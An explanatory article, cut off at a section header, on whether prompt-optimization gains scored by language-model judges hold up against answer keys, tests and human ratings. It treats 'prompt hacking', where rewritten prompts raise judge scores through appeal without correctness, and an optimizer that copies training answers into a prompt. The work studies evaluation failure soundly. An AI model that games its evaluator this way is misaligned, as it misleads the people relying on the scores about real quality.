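# Do judge-scored prompt improvements survive ground-truth and human evaluation?

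## How a prompt is improved against a language-model judge

Prompt optimization automatically rewrites the instructions that a language model follows in a task. These instructions are the *task prompt*, and each question, document or case the model applies them to is an *input*. A *prompt optimizer* proposes new versions of the task prompt, scores the outputs each version produces, and keeps the highest-scoring version. Teams that have no list of correct answers often use a second language model, the *judge*, to score the outputs.

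Suppose a telephone company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their bills. Someone on the team writes the first task prompt, called the *baseline prompt*, and the team then runs an optimizer to improve it. The judge gives the new prompt's answers an average score of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the baseline. The team must decide whether to deploy the new prompt. Customers want the right amount and the right due date, and the higher score is some evidence that they will get them more often. The strength of that evidence depends on what caused the increase, and the optimization loop can raise scores in several ways.

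### One run of the loop

Optimizers differ in detail. The steps below follow the order in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), with a judge doing the scoring.

1. The team splits its inputs into a feedback set, which supplies material for rewriting, and a selection set, which ranks the candidates. The optimizer scores the baseline prompt on the selection set.
2. The optimizer draws a small batch from the feedback set, runs the current prompt on it and records the outputs.
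3. The judge scores each output and writes a criticism of it, for instance that the answer gives the total but leaves the late fee unexplained.
4. Another model, the rewriter, receives the current prompt, the outputs, the scores and the criticism, and writes a new prompt meant to cure the faults.
5. The optimizer runs the new prompt on the same small batch. If the score fails to rise, it throws the new prompt away.
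6. If the score does rise, the new prompt joins a pool of candidates and the optimizer scores it on the whole selection set.
7. The optimizer takes a candidate from the pool and returns to step 2. When the budget runs out, it hands back the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Only the text of the prompt changes, and the model's weights stay fixed. A search that keeps rewriting the current leader tends to get stuck, so in step 7 GEPA considers every candidate with the top score on at least one selection input. It drops any that another candidate dominates and draws at random from the rest, with better odds for candidates that lead on more inputs.

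The judge's scores determine which prompts survive this loop, and its criticism guides what the rewriter tries next. Suppose the telephone company's judge gives higher scores for apologies. The judge will then recommend apologies in its criticism, the rewriter will add an instruction to apologize, and the new prompt will be kept because it scores higher.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on optimization loops in production, divides the work further by having one model diagnose failures and another draft the edit. The critic may not propose wording, and the drafter may not run tests. Wahi separates the jobs because a single model doing both can invent an explanation that justifies an edit it was already going to make. The loop keeps an edit that has passed its other checks as long as the pass rate on the training cases does not fall.

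### What feedback the optimizers use

GEPA revises a prompt using a score and any text produced during scoring, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet criteria. The score can come from stored answers, unit tests or a rubric. Agrawal and colleagues mostly used stored answers and automatic checks in their experiments, but a team that has neither can use a language-model judge instead.

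In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) improve prompts using written criticism, which they treat as the counterpart of the gradients that train a neural network. One model call criticizes the output in light of its evaluation. The next call uses that criticism to identify what was wrong with the prompt, and a last call rewrites the prompt. With a batch of inputs, the rewriter receives the criticisms for all of them together. The same method can also improve a single answer, such as a piece of code, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish from optimizing a prompt. This distinction matters when reading the evidence because a fix that helps one answer may not help a prompt that has to work on future inputs.

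Preference-based optimizers replace the score with a choice: the judge compares what two prompts produced on the same input and picks the better output. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, run this as a tournament. Let $\mu(i,j)$ be the probability that prompt $i$ beats prompt $j$ on an input. The winning prompt is the one with the highest Copeland score,

$$C(i) = \left|\{\,j \neq i : \mu(i,j) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}\right|,$$

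which is the number of rivals that it beats more than half the time. Playing every match is expensive. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, and on 50 inputs that comes to 9,500 calls to the judge. The optimizer therefore spends its calls on pairs whose outcome is still uncertain, and every so often it adds a variant of the current leader to the pool.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) has the judge explain its choice as well. A rewriter uses the explanation to revise the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The judge sees the outputs and a written list of criteria but never the prompts, so a prompt's wording can affect the choice only through its outputs.

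For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues have the judge pick the correct answer when two prompts lead to different answers, and the better reasoning when the answers agree. A prompt can therefore win many comparisons without answering more questions correctly, because the judge can prefer its reasoning on questions that would be ties if scored against an answer key.

### Kinds of judge

A *pointwise* judge scores one output, and a *pairwise* judge chooses between two. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, add listwise judges, which rank a larger set. The instructions can be very short. In a sample pointwise instruction from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must write out its reasoning and then give a single rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Because the rating combines all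 three, an answer that becomes much clearer and slightly less accurate may well gain a point.

Wu and colleagues prefer pairwise judging because pointwise scores are hard to calibrate. A 7 for one output may not mean the same as a 7 for another. But a pairwise choice can depend on which output comes first, so they shuffle the order.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a *rubric-based* judge as one that gives a yes or a no on each criterion in a list, which can differ for each input. Chen and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any judge that receives written criteria before it gives a verdict. Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently than "how good is this from 1 to 10?", but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. For example, if the criterion in the telephone company's rubric is whether the answer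 states a due date, an answer with the wrong due date passes.

Each of these judges can work with or without a correct answer. A *reference-free* judge receives only the input and the output, perhaps with a rubric, and has to work out whether the output is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends supplying a reference answer for factual tasks, where the judge may lack the knowledge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a good reference helps discourage judges from favoring long-winded or irrelevant detail. Even with a reference, the judge must still decide whether the output agrees with it, which is easy when the answer is a number and much harder when it is a page of advice.

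Teams use language-model judges mainly because the alternatives are slow or do not fit the task. Many different replies to an angry customer can be equally good, so no stored answer will match them all, and older automatic metrics that compare an output with a reference text capture only part of what makes it good. People can judge quality, but they are expensive. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert annotation of 640 long research documents, or roughly $3.50 each. In one set of experiments, GEPA's budgets ranged from about 1,800 to 7,000 scored outputs per task. At $3.50 each, human scoring of 7,000 outputs would cost close to $25,000. Shorter outputs would be cheaper to score, but the optimizer would still have to wait for people in every round.

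Labels may also come too late. Wu and colleagues describe companies that need a reasonable prompt to launch a text classifier before they have a large labeled dataset. Even Wahi, whose field report is mostly about judges' failures, calls language-model judges the only scalable option when the evaluation depends on meaning.

### Measures that the optimizer never used

To find out whether a higher judge score reflects better work, a team needs a *verified measure*, a measure of quality that the optimization did not use. There are three main kinds.

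An *answer key* holds the correct answer for each input, and an output counts as right if it matches that answer. The telephone company can use its billing records as an answer key, at least for amounts and dates.

An *executable test* is a program that checks the output. Unit tests, for example, run code and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. Programs can also check some prose. IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark that Singhal and colleagues use, counts an output as correct only if it passes every automatic check for the input's instructions.

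In a *blinded human rating*, people grade or compare outputs without knowing which prompt produced them. Unlike an answer key or a program, they can assess qualities such as tact or usefulness.

A verified measure can still be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical companion to the field report, warns that independent tests and expert labels can be incomplete or wrong, and asks that a study state what its independent evaluation measures. A test suite covers only the cases its author thought of. The advantage of a verified measure is that the optimizer has had no opportunity to adapt to its mistakes.

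### Four explanations of a higher score

Wahi opens the theoretical paper by asking whether a higher score means a system is better at the task or better at satisfying the evaluator. An optimized prompt's score can also rise because the selected prompt scored well by chance or because answers leaked into it. All four can contribute to the gain in a single run.

The judge's scores may rise because the outputs are better. For example, if the model kept confusing the billing date with the due date, the rewriter might add a line explaining the difference, and the judge would then give higher scores because more of the answers are right.

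The outputs may have more *appeal*, meaning anything that raises the judge's score without making the output better on a verified measure. The apologies at the telephone company are appeal if customers get the same amounts and dates as before and rate the replies no higher. Wahi's field report describes a real case, in which a rewritten prompt wrapped every explanation in the vocabulary that the judge rewarded. Singhal and colleagues use the term *prompt hacking* for prompts that exploit the evaluation criteria instead of meeting their intent. This can happen without the rewriter intending it, because a rule that keeps the highest-scoring prompt also keeps whatever appeal contributed to its score.

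Chance can also inflate the measured gain. Judge scores vary with the inputs in the batch and from one run to the next, so an optimizer that keeps the best of many candidates tends to keep one that scored high partly by luck. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) points out, for model selection in general, that the expected maximum of several noisy evaluations rises with the number of choices made on the same data. A longer search can therefore produce a larger measured gain even when none of its candidates is better than the baseline.

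Finally, answers or labels may have leaked into the prompt. The rewriter reads real inputs and real criticism, and if the judge works with reference answers, the criticism may include them. GEPA instructs its rewriter to find all the "niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, since the model may not have it later. Much of this information is legitimate, such as the company's rule on late fees. But the instruction doesn't distinguish a rule that holds for every customer from the answer to one customer's question. Agrawal and colleagues print an optimized prompt for a document-search system, and it includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The query is harmless as an illustration, but it shows how easily details of one case can end up in instructions meant for every case. A prompt can also leak answers without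 containing them, by telling a model with file access to read them from where they are stored. Wahi's loop scans every proposed edit for such instructions.

No single check catches all of these. Wahi notes that new inputs and independent evaluators solve different problems. If the telephone company's team runs both prompts on next month's questions with the same judge, answers memorized from this month's questions stop helping and a candidate that won by luck loses its advantage, but the apologies still earn points. If the team instead checks this month's answers against the billing records, the apologies earn nothing, but a leaked answer still passes because it is correct for that input. To justify deployment, the team would need to compare the prompts on questions that weren't used in optimization, checking answers against the billing records and using human ratings for whatever the records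 do not cover.

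## What it means for a judge-scored gain to survive

Suppose the telephone company's team runs both prompts on fresh questions and checks every answer against the billing records. For simplicity, suppose its judge now accepts or rejects each answer instead of scoring it out of 10. The judge accepts 70% of the baseline prompt's answers and 83% of the new prompt's. That 13-point difference is the *judge-scored gain*. The *verified gain* is the corresponding difference in the verified measure, which here is the share of answers that match the records.

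The records show that 60% of the baseline's answers were right. If at least 73% of the new prompt's answers are right, the judge-scored gain has fully survived. If the figure is between 60% and 73%, the gain has partly survived. At 60% it has vanished, and below 60% it has reversed, meaning the prompt that the judge scores higher gets more bills wrong. With a few hundred questions, these outcomes can be hard to tell apart, because a verified gain of one point, give or take three, is consistent with several of them.

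### Why a generous judge can be harmless

The *judge–truth gap* is the judge's pass rate minus verified accuracy. For the baseline it is 10 points, which looks like a reason to distrust the judge. In the framework paper, Wahi explains why the size of the gap settles little. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average quality of the outputs under prompt $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the average score from the judge. The gap is

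$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

If the judge adds the same amount $c$ to every output's true quality, the gap equals $c$ for every prompt. The outputs keep their order, the optimizer picks the prompt it would have picked with perfect scores, and $c$ cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other.

Trouble starts when the gap differs between prompts. Wahi therefore suggests reporting its change from the baseline, which separates errors the judge was making all along from errors that optimization added. Writing $\pi_0$ for the baseline and $\pi_1$ for the new prompt,

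$$g(\pi_1) - g(\pi_0) = \underbrace{[\hat J(\pi_1) - \hat J(\pi_0)]}_{\text{judge-scored gain}} - \underbrace{[J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_0)]}_{\text{verified gain}}.$$

A toy calculation in the same paper illustrates this. It has five possible outputs with known probabilities and known quality, and a restricted way of shifting the probabilities stands in for rewriting a prompt. Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts behave like this. One faulty scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. Optimizing for its score raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.79 and true quality from 0.31 to 0.60, so the gain survives in part. Another scorer overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Optimizing for that score raises it much less, from 0.75 to 0.87, but true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The gap between this scorer's average and true quality was already 0.44 before optimization, but a scorer that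 overrated every output by 0.44 would have had the same gap and done no harm.

Wahi also bounds how much the gap can change. If the scoring error always stays within a range of width $M$, then

$$|g(\pi_1) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2},$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the model behaves under the two prompts. This sounds like an argument for keeping edits short, but the length of an edit doesn't control $d$. One added line can change every answer. Nor does a large $d$ imply a large gap, because the model's behavior may have moved away from the outputs that the judge overrates.

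A change in the gap also needs to be reported with the separate changes in score and accuracy. A 13-point widening could come from a 13-point rise in the score with no change in accuracy, or from a 13-point fall in accuracy with no change in the score.

### Splitting the gain into substance and appeal

To see why a pass rate rose, the team needs three quantities for each prompt. Accuracy $A$ is the share of outputs that are correct. The *true acceptance rate* $T$ is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* $F$ is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, combines them into the pass rate:

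$$p = A\,T + (1-A)\,F.$$

Accepted outputs are either correct ones that the judge recognized or wrong ones that it let through.

Now compare two prompts. Write $\Delta$ for the new prompt's value minus the baseline's, and a bar for the average of the two values. The change in a product is the change in each factor times the average of the other, so

$$\Delta(A\,T) = \Delta A\,\bar T + \bar A\,\Delta T,$$

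$$\Delta[(1-A)\,F] = -\Delta A\,\bar F + (1-\bar A)\,\Delta F.$$

Adding these gives

$$\Delta p = \underbrace{\Delta A\,(\bar T - \bar F)}_{\text{substance}} + \underbrace{\bar A\,\Delta T + (1-\bar A)\,\Delta F}_{\text{appeal}}.$$

The substance term is the part of the rise that comes from more outputs being correct, and the appeal term is the part that comes from the judge accepting equally correct outputs more often.

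Here are four invented rewrites of the telephone company's prompt. All have the same pass rate after rounding, so the team can't use the judge's scores to choose among them.

| Prompt | $A$ | $T$ | $F$ | Pass rate | Substance | Appeal | Verified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0 | +0.13 | 0 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.83 | +0.13 | 0 | +0.26 |
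| D | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.83 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.83 | −0.02 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

Prompt B gets no more bills right than the baseline. Its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge accepts 65% of them, compared with 40% of the baseline's. That accounts for 10 of the 13 points gained. The other 3 come from the judge accepting correct answers it used to reject. With prompt C, the judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as it did with the baseline, and the whole gain comes from getting more bills right.

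C's accuracy rose by 26 points, twice the judge-scored gain. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) shows that when $T$ and $F$ are the same for both versions of a system, the judge-scored gain equals the verified gain times $T - F$. Here $T - F$ is 0.5, so the judge-scored gain is half of any real improvement. The two gains have the same sign as long as the judge accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

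Prompt D's verified gain matches its judge-scored gain, so by the definition above the gain survived in full, and the judge–truth gap is unchanged. Yet about half of the judge-scored rise is appeal. The judge understates real improvements, and this happened to cancel its new leniency. This hardly matters for deciding whether to deploy D, since customers do get 13 points more accuracy, but it matters if the team plans to keep optimizing against the same judge, because the next rewrite may make the judge more lenient without improving accuracy.

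Unequal error rates can also hide a real improvement. In an example from Schultzberg, a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. A change to the system raises accuracy by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge accepts only 87% of correct outputs in the new style. The judge's score therefore falls by a quarter of a point, and an optimizer would reject the change. Scoring more inputs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Human labels on outputs from both versions can reveal the change in the judge's acceptance rate and, if there are enough of them, correct for it.

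Zhou found a result very close to prompt B's, but by training a model rather than rewriting a prompt. Zhou trained a language model on grade-school math problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. Its pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while its accuracy stayed near 0.20, and the false acceptance rate rose from 0.65 to about 0.91. The decomposition applies to any two versions of a system, but these magnitudes may not carry over to prompts, which may not be able to change a model's errors as thoroughly as training can. The model's low accuracy also left unusual room for a judge–truth gap, which can never exceed the share of wrong outputs.

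The closest case involving an actual prompt comes from Wahi's production work, where a rewrite adopted vocabulary the judge favored. The judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The gain looks like almost pure appeal, although the explanations could in principle have improved on their own, since the precision figure did not measure their quality. The case for appeal therefore rests partly on the presence of the judge's vocabulary in the prompt.

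The term labeled appeal can also increase when no answer has become more persuasive. Suppose half of the baseline's wrong answers are blatant, and the judge accepts 20% of those, while the other half are subtle, and it accepts 60%. The baseline's overall false acceptance rate is then 0.40. A new prompt fixes every blatant error and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises to 0.80, and the false acceptance rate rises to 0.60 because only subtle errors remain. The formula attributes 6 points of the 14-point rise in judge score to appeal. The team would have to compare errors of the same kind under the two prompts to detect this.

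(The use of averages is a convention. Schultzberg weights the change in accuracy by the baseline's $T - F$ and the changes in $T$ and $F$ by the new version's accuracy. For prompt D this moves less than half a point from one column to the other.)

### The judge score as a surrogate endpoint

A judge's verdict on a prompt serves the same purpose as a *surrogate endpoint* in a medical trial. Waiting for deaths makes a trial slow, so researchers often measure something they can observe sooner, such as tumor growth. The judge's verdict is also quick to get, and the team hopes that a change in it will predict a change in what customers get.

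The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known test of a surrogate in 1989. According to *Informed decision‐making*, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received must not help you predict the outcome any better. For prompts, answers the judge accepts must be equally likely to be correct whichever prompt produced them, and the same must hold for answers it rejects.

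Prompt B fails Prentice's condition because only 69% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 77% of the baseline's. Prompt C also fails, because 93% of its accepted answers are correct. Prentice's condition is therefore different from equal error rates, and an imperfect judge cannot satisfy both when accuracy changes. If the condition did hold here, a pass rate of 0.83 would correspond to an accuracy of about 67%, far from both B's 60% and C's 86%. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It also seems to be the wrong standard for this purpose, because prompt C fails it by being more accurate than its score implied.

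Teams mostly need protection from the opposite error. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes themselves worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recount the standard example in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. A drug won approval because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

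They describe three ways in which this can happen, and each has a counterpart in prompt optimization:

- The treatment may have a separate, harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. An instruction to answer in two confident sentences could please the judge while causing the model to skip a step in adding up the bill.
- Something else may drive both the surrogate and the outcome. Easy questions get answers that are both fluent and correct, so fluency and correctness go together across questions even if making an answer more fluent never makes it more correct.
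- The benefits may fall on different cases. The judge may see improvement on simple questions about due dates while accuracy falls on disputed charges.

So a judge that agrees well with human labels can still lead a team to choose the wrong prompt. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with equal or better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and the treated group must do at least as well as the untreated group at any given surrogate value. Prompt C meets the last condition because both its accepted and its rejected answers are correct more often than the baseline's, but Prompt B does not. Checking this requires verified labels for both prompts, and a team with those labels could measure the verified gain directly.

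An easier approach is to check the judge's record. Schultzberg argues that a team deciding what to deploy needs to know whether judge-scored gains have predicted real gains across many earlier changes, which is different from knowing whether the judge labels individual outputs well. According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, VanderWeele's *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013) reached a similar view about medicine, that evidence from multiple trials is the most effective way to assess the risk of the surrogate paradox.

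Schultzberg analyzed 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of randomized tests in which a website showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language-model judge rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get. After correction for measurement noise, gains in the judge's scores explained about 2% of the variation in click gains. This shows that even precise scores of one quality can be nearly useless for predicting another. The result doesn't estimate how well judges do in general, because these were edited headlines rather than optimized prompts, and clarity is a different goal from clicks.

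Pooling different kinds of changes can also mislead. In a simulation, Schultzberg set the explained share at 72% for changes resembling prompt tweaks and 2% for changes resembling model swaps. Pooling them gave 27%, which was wrong for both. Even a good record offers less protection when gains are small. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that the paradox remains possible under a very strong correlation if the treatment effects are close to zero. Gains are often this small late in a long optimization run, when each new prompt scores only a point or so higher than the last.

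### Style, scales and ratios

How much of a gain counts as substance and how much as appeal depends on the verified measure. Billing records contain nothing about courtesy, so if a new prompt makes the answers more courteous and the judge rewards that, a comparison with the records counts the whole gain as appeal. This is a mistake if the company wants courteous answers, and it then needs a measure that covers courtesy, most likely blinded human ratings.

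A judge of tact has to tell courtesy from the appearance of courtesy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) offers a useful test, in which a valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged and changes it when a minimal edit alters that quality. Whether an edit should change the verdict therefore depends on the criterion. Adding an apology for an overcharge doesn't change an answer's accuracy but may well make it more tactful. Adding a third apology probably improves neither, and a judge of tact that gives extra credit for it is responding to the appearance of courtesy.

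People respond to form as well. In the same work, models given only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers. The voters may not have been fooled, since a clear layout can make an answer better and careful answers may tend to look careful. But the result means that people rating style need to answer specific questions, such as whether the customer could find the amount due, and not just give a general preference.

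Judges and verified measures also often use different scales. The company's original judge score rose from 7.2 to 8.1 out of 10. If accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, subtracting one gain from the other would give a meaningless number, so Wahi defines the gap only for scores on a declared common scale. The team could count any score of 8 or more as a pass, but the choice of cutoff can change the conclusion. Two answers scoring 7 and 7 have a higher average than two scoring 4 and 9, but only the second pair contains a pass. The team should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing the results.

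The verified gain divided by the judge-scored gain, as in "half the gain survived", is a reasonable summary for large gains but an unreliable one for small gains. Suppose the judge-scored gain is 2 points and the verified gain is 1 point, a ratio of one half. With 500 separate questions per prompt, the standard error on the judge-scored gain is about 3 points, so its true value could be 0.2 points, which would make the ratio 5, or −1 point, which would make the ratio −1. A ratio of −1 is also ambiguous, because it can describe a prompt whose judge score rose while its accuracy fell. Medical researchers have a similar problem with the proportion of a treatment's effect that a surrogate explains, which, as *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes, is undefined when the treatment has no effect. Reporting the two gains side by side, each with its margin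 of error, avoids the division.

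## Gains that shrink on new inputs

A judge-scored gain usually shrinks on inputs the optimizer never used, even when the judge stays the same. This can happen even with an unbiased judge, because luck partly determines which prompt scores highest.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Imagine an optimizer that tries seven equally good prompts, each with a true average score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores each one on 24 inputs, and scores vary from input to input with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each average then has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{24} = 0.061$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of seven averages lies about 1.35 standard errors above the truth, so the expected inflation is

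$$1.35 \times 0.061 \approx 0.08.$$

The winner scores about 0.78 and seems to have gained 8 points. On new inputs its expected score is 0.70 again.

For $K$ equally good prompts and $n$ inputs, the inflation is $\kappa_K\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation per input and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for four prompts, 1.35 for seven and 1.77 for sixteen, so a longer search adds inflation slowly. More inputs reduce it slowly too: getting from 0.08 down to 0.02 in this example takes about 410 inputs. (Some papers replace $\kappa_K$ with $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, which is much too high for short searches. For four prompts it gives 1.67.)

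Real candidates differ in quality, so the top scorer is more likely to be a better prompt. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculate how much of its lead is still luck. If the candidates' true quality has standard deviation $s$ and the noise in their average scores has standard deviation $e$, luck accounts for a fraction $e^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate. They tested this by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scoring every rewrite on 600 held-out inputs as well. When they chose the winner using 16 inputs, between 1% and 51% of its lead was real, depending on the model and task.

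Keeping only apparent improvements makes the problem worse when most rewrites do harm. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 6 points and the measurement has a standard error of 6 points, the rewrite will still look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, the measured gain will average about 3 points. Hu and Tang found that most rewrites did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace.

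### What scoring on the same inputs changes

The figure of 0.08 assumes independent errors, as if each prompt had been given its own 24 inputs. GEPA instead scores its candidates on a common selection set, so part of the error is shared. Write the error in prompt $k$'s average as $C + \eta_k$, where $C$ comes from the inputs being easier or harder than usual for every prompt, and $\eta_k$ is specific to prompt $k$. Then

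$$\max_k\,(C + \eta_k) = C + \max_k \eta_k.$$

An easy set of inputs raises every prompt's average by the same $C$. This doesn't change which prompt wins, and $C$ cancels when the team subtracts the baseline's score from the winner's, so only the $\eta_k$ inflate the gain.

The benefit of sharing inputs depends on how strongly the prompts' scores are correlated. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with a standard deviation of about 0.29 for each of two prompts, and its effect size implies a standard deviation of 0.32 for the difference between the prompts on the same input. If the scores were uncorrelated, that difference would have a standard deviation of 0.41. The prompt-specific part of each score therefore has a standard deviation of about $0.32/\sqrt{2} = 0.23$, and the expected inflation for seven prompts on 24 inputs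 falls from 0.08 to about 0.06. The benefit would be larger for two prompts that give the same answer to most inputs. Sharing inputs does not reduce the part of $\eta_k$ that comes from a judge scoring the same output differently on different days.

Reusing the same inputs in every round also lets chance gains accumulate. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, with 16 selection inputs, the current prompt's score was inflated by 7.6 points over the first three rounds and by 13.6 points after the tenth.

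### How much of the gain disappears

Hu and Tang also ran GEPA itself, scored its outputs exactly against stored answers, and compared the gain on its selection set with the gain on 600 held-out inputs. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for GEPA and for SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions placed before the model's task. Both studies scored outputs with a program, so none of the shrinkage below comes from a judge.

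| Study | Optimizer and task | Selection inputs | Gain on selection set (points) | Gain on held-out inputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang | GEPA, classifying questions | 16 | +38.8 | +19.2 |
| Hu and Tang | GEPA, classifying bank messages | 16 | +18.8 | +1.2 |
| Hu and Tang | GEPA, grade-school math | 16 | +6.2 | −0.9 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | GEPA, competition math | 100 | +6.0 | +4.4 |
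| Giummarra and colleagues | SkillOpt, competition math | 50 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | GEPA, multi-step questions | 100 | +1.3 | −0.8 |

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection set but only 5.2 on test inputs. In *SPLICE* (2026), the score of a prompt for rating sentiment rose from 54.0 to 59.9 on the selection set but only from 56.2 to 56.3 on test inputs.

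Gains shrink most when the starting prompt is already strong, since there is little real improvement left to find. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts with 16 selection inputs, the apparent gain was 25 points on each of the two classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

With 256 selection inputs, the two measures of GEPA's gain over the original prompts differed by at most 3 points, but the prompts it found were no better. A larger selection set uses up the budget faster, and at 1,000 scored outputs GEPA had made only a tenth as many rewrites as with 16 inputs. So a small selection set can be a reasonable choice for searching, as long as nobody treats its score as the size of the gain. Agrawal and colleagues reported GEPA's results on separate test sets, so this inflation doesn't affect their published gains.

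A team can estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. Giummarra and colleagues took the difference between the winning prompt and the baseline on each selection input, shifted the differences so that they averaged zero, and flipped their signs at random to simulate a candidate with no real advantage. They simulated as many candidates as the optimizer tried, recorded the best one's gain, and repeated this 20,000 times. For GEPA on competition math, the median simulated gain was 1.9 points and only 5% of the gains exceeded 4.9, so the observed gain of 6.0 looked real, and most of it remained on new inputs. For SkillOpt on the same task, the median simulated gain was 6.2 points, slightly more than the observed gain.

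Passing this test wouldn't guarantee a gain on new inputs. With a different model, SkillOpt raised the selection-set score on the multi-step questions from 0.620 to 0.776, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues hadn't kept the data needed to simulate luck for that run, but a gain that large would be hard to attribute to selection alone.

### A research agent tested on new topics

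These studies scored outputs with programs. In the most detailed study where much of the score came from language-model judges, Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to rewrite two system prompts in an agent that writes research reports with citations. One prompt is for an orchestrator, which plans the work and assembles the report, and the other is for a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of news documents.

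The reward for a report is

$$R = G\,(0.25\,L + 0.30\,V + 0.30\,S + 0.15\,N).$$

$G$ is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer scores zero however good its citations are. $L$ is the share of citations whose links exist in the collection, and $N$ is a score for citation numbering. Judges supply $V$, the share of citations whose source is relevant, and $S$, the share whose source supports the specific claim.

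Lumer and colleagues grouped the tasks by source article before splitting them, so that no topic appeared in more than one set. They used 24 training tasks for feedback, 24 tasks for selection and 500 for testing. On the selection set, the reward rose from 0.672 for the baseline to 0.874 for the best of seven candidates, a gain of 0.202. On the test set, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The new prompts did better on 287 test tasks and worse on 147.

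About 40% of the gain remained on new topics. The gain shrank by 0.123, of which 0.093 came from the winner scoring higher on the selection set than on the test set, and 0.030 came from the baseline scoring lower on the selection set. The total drop is about twice the 0.06 expected from picking the best of seven equal prompts, but a difference measured on 24 inputs has a standard error of about 0.065, so chance could explain the rest.

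Repeating the whole optimization with two other random seeds gave selection gains of 0.290 and 0.147, with test gains of 0.130 and 0.112 respectively. The test gains in all three runs were clearly above zero and, on average, half the size of the selection gains. The drop from selection to test ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, so the drop in one run is a poor predictor of the drop in another.

#### The memorized answer key

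GEPA had filled nearly half of the winning prompts, by word count, with training questions, their answers and source links. This memorized material is very unlikely to have raised the selection score, because the selection tasks covered different topics from the training questions.

Lumer and colleagues also tested whether the answer key helped on the questions it had been copied from. On the 24 training tasks, the new prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics. With so few tasks, that result alone can't rule out a sizable benefit from the key. The share of correct answers is more informative. It was 0.92 both with and without the new prompts. The baseline already answered about 22 of the 24 questions correctly, so the key could have corrected only about two more. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was smaller for topics in the key (0.071) than for the others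 (0.154).

The key does not seem to have helped here, but that may not hold for tasks where the model doesn't already know or find most of the answers. Such a key is still worth removing, because it lengthens the prompt and will become wrong when the facts change.

#### What made the gain carry over

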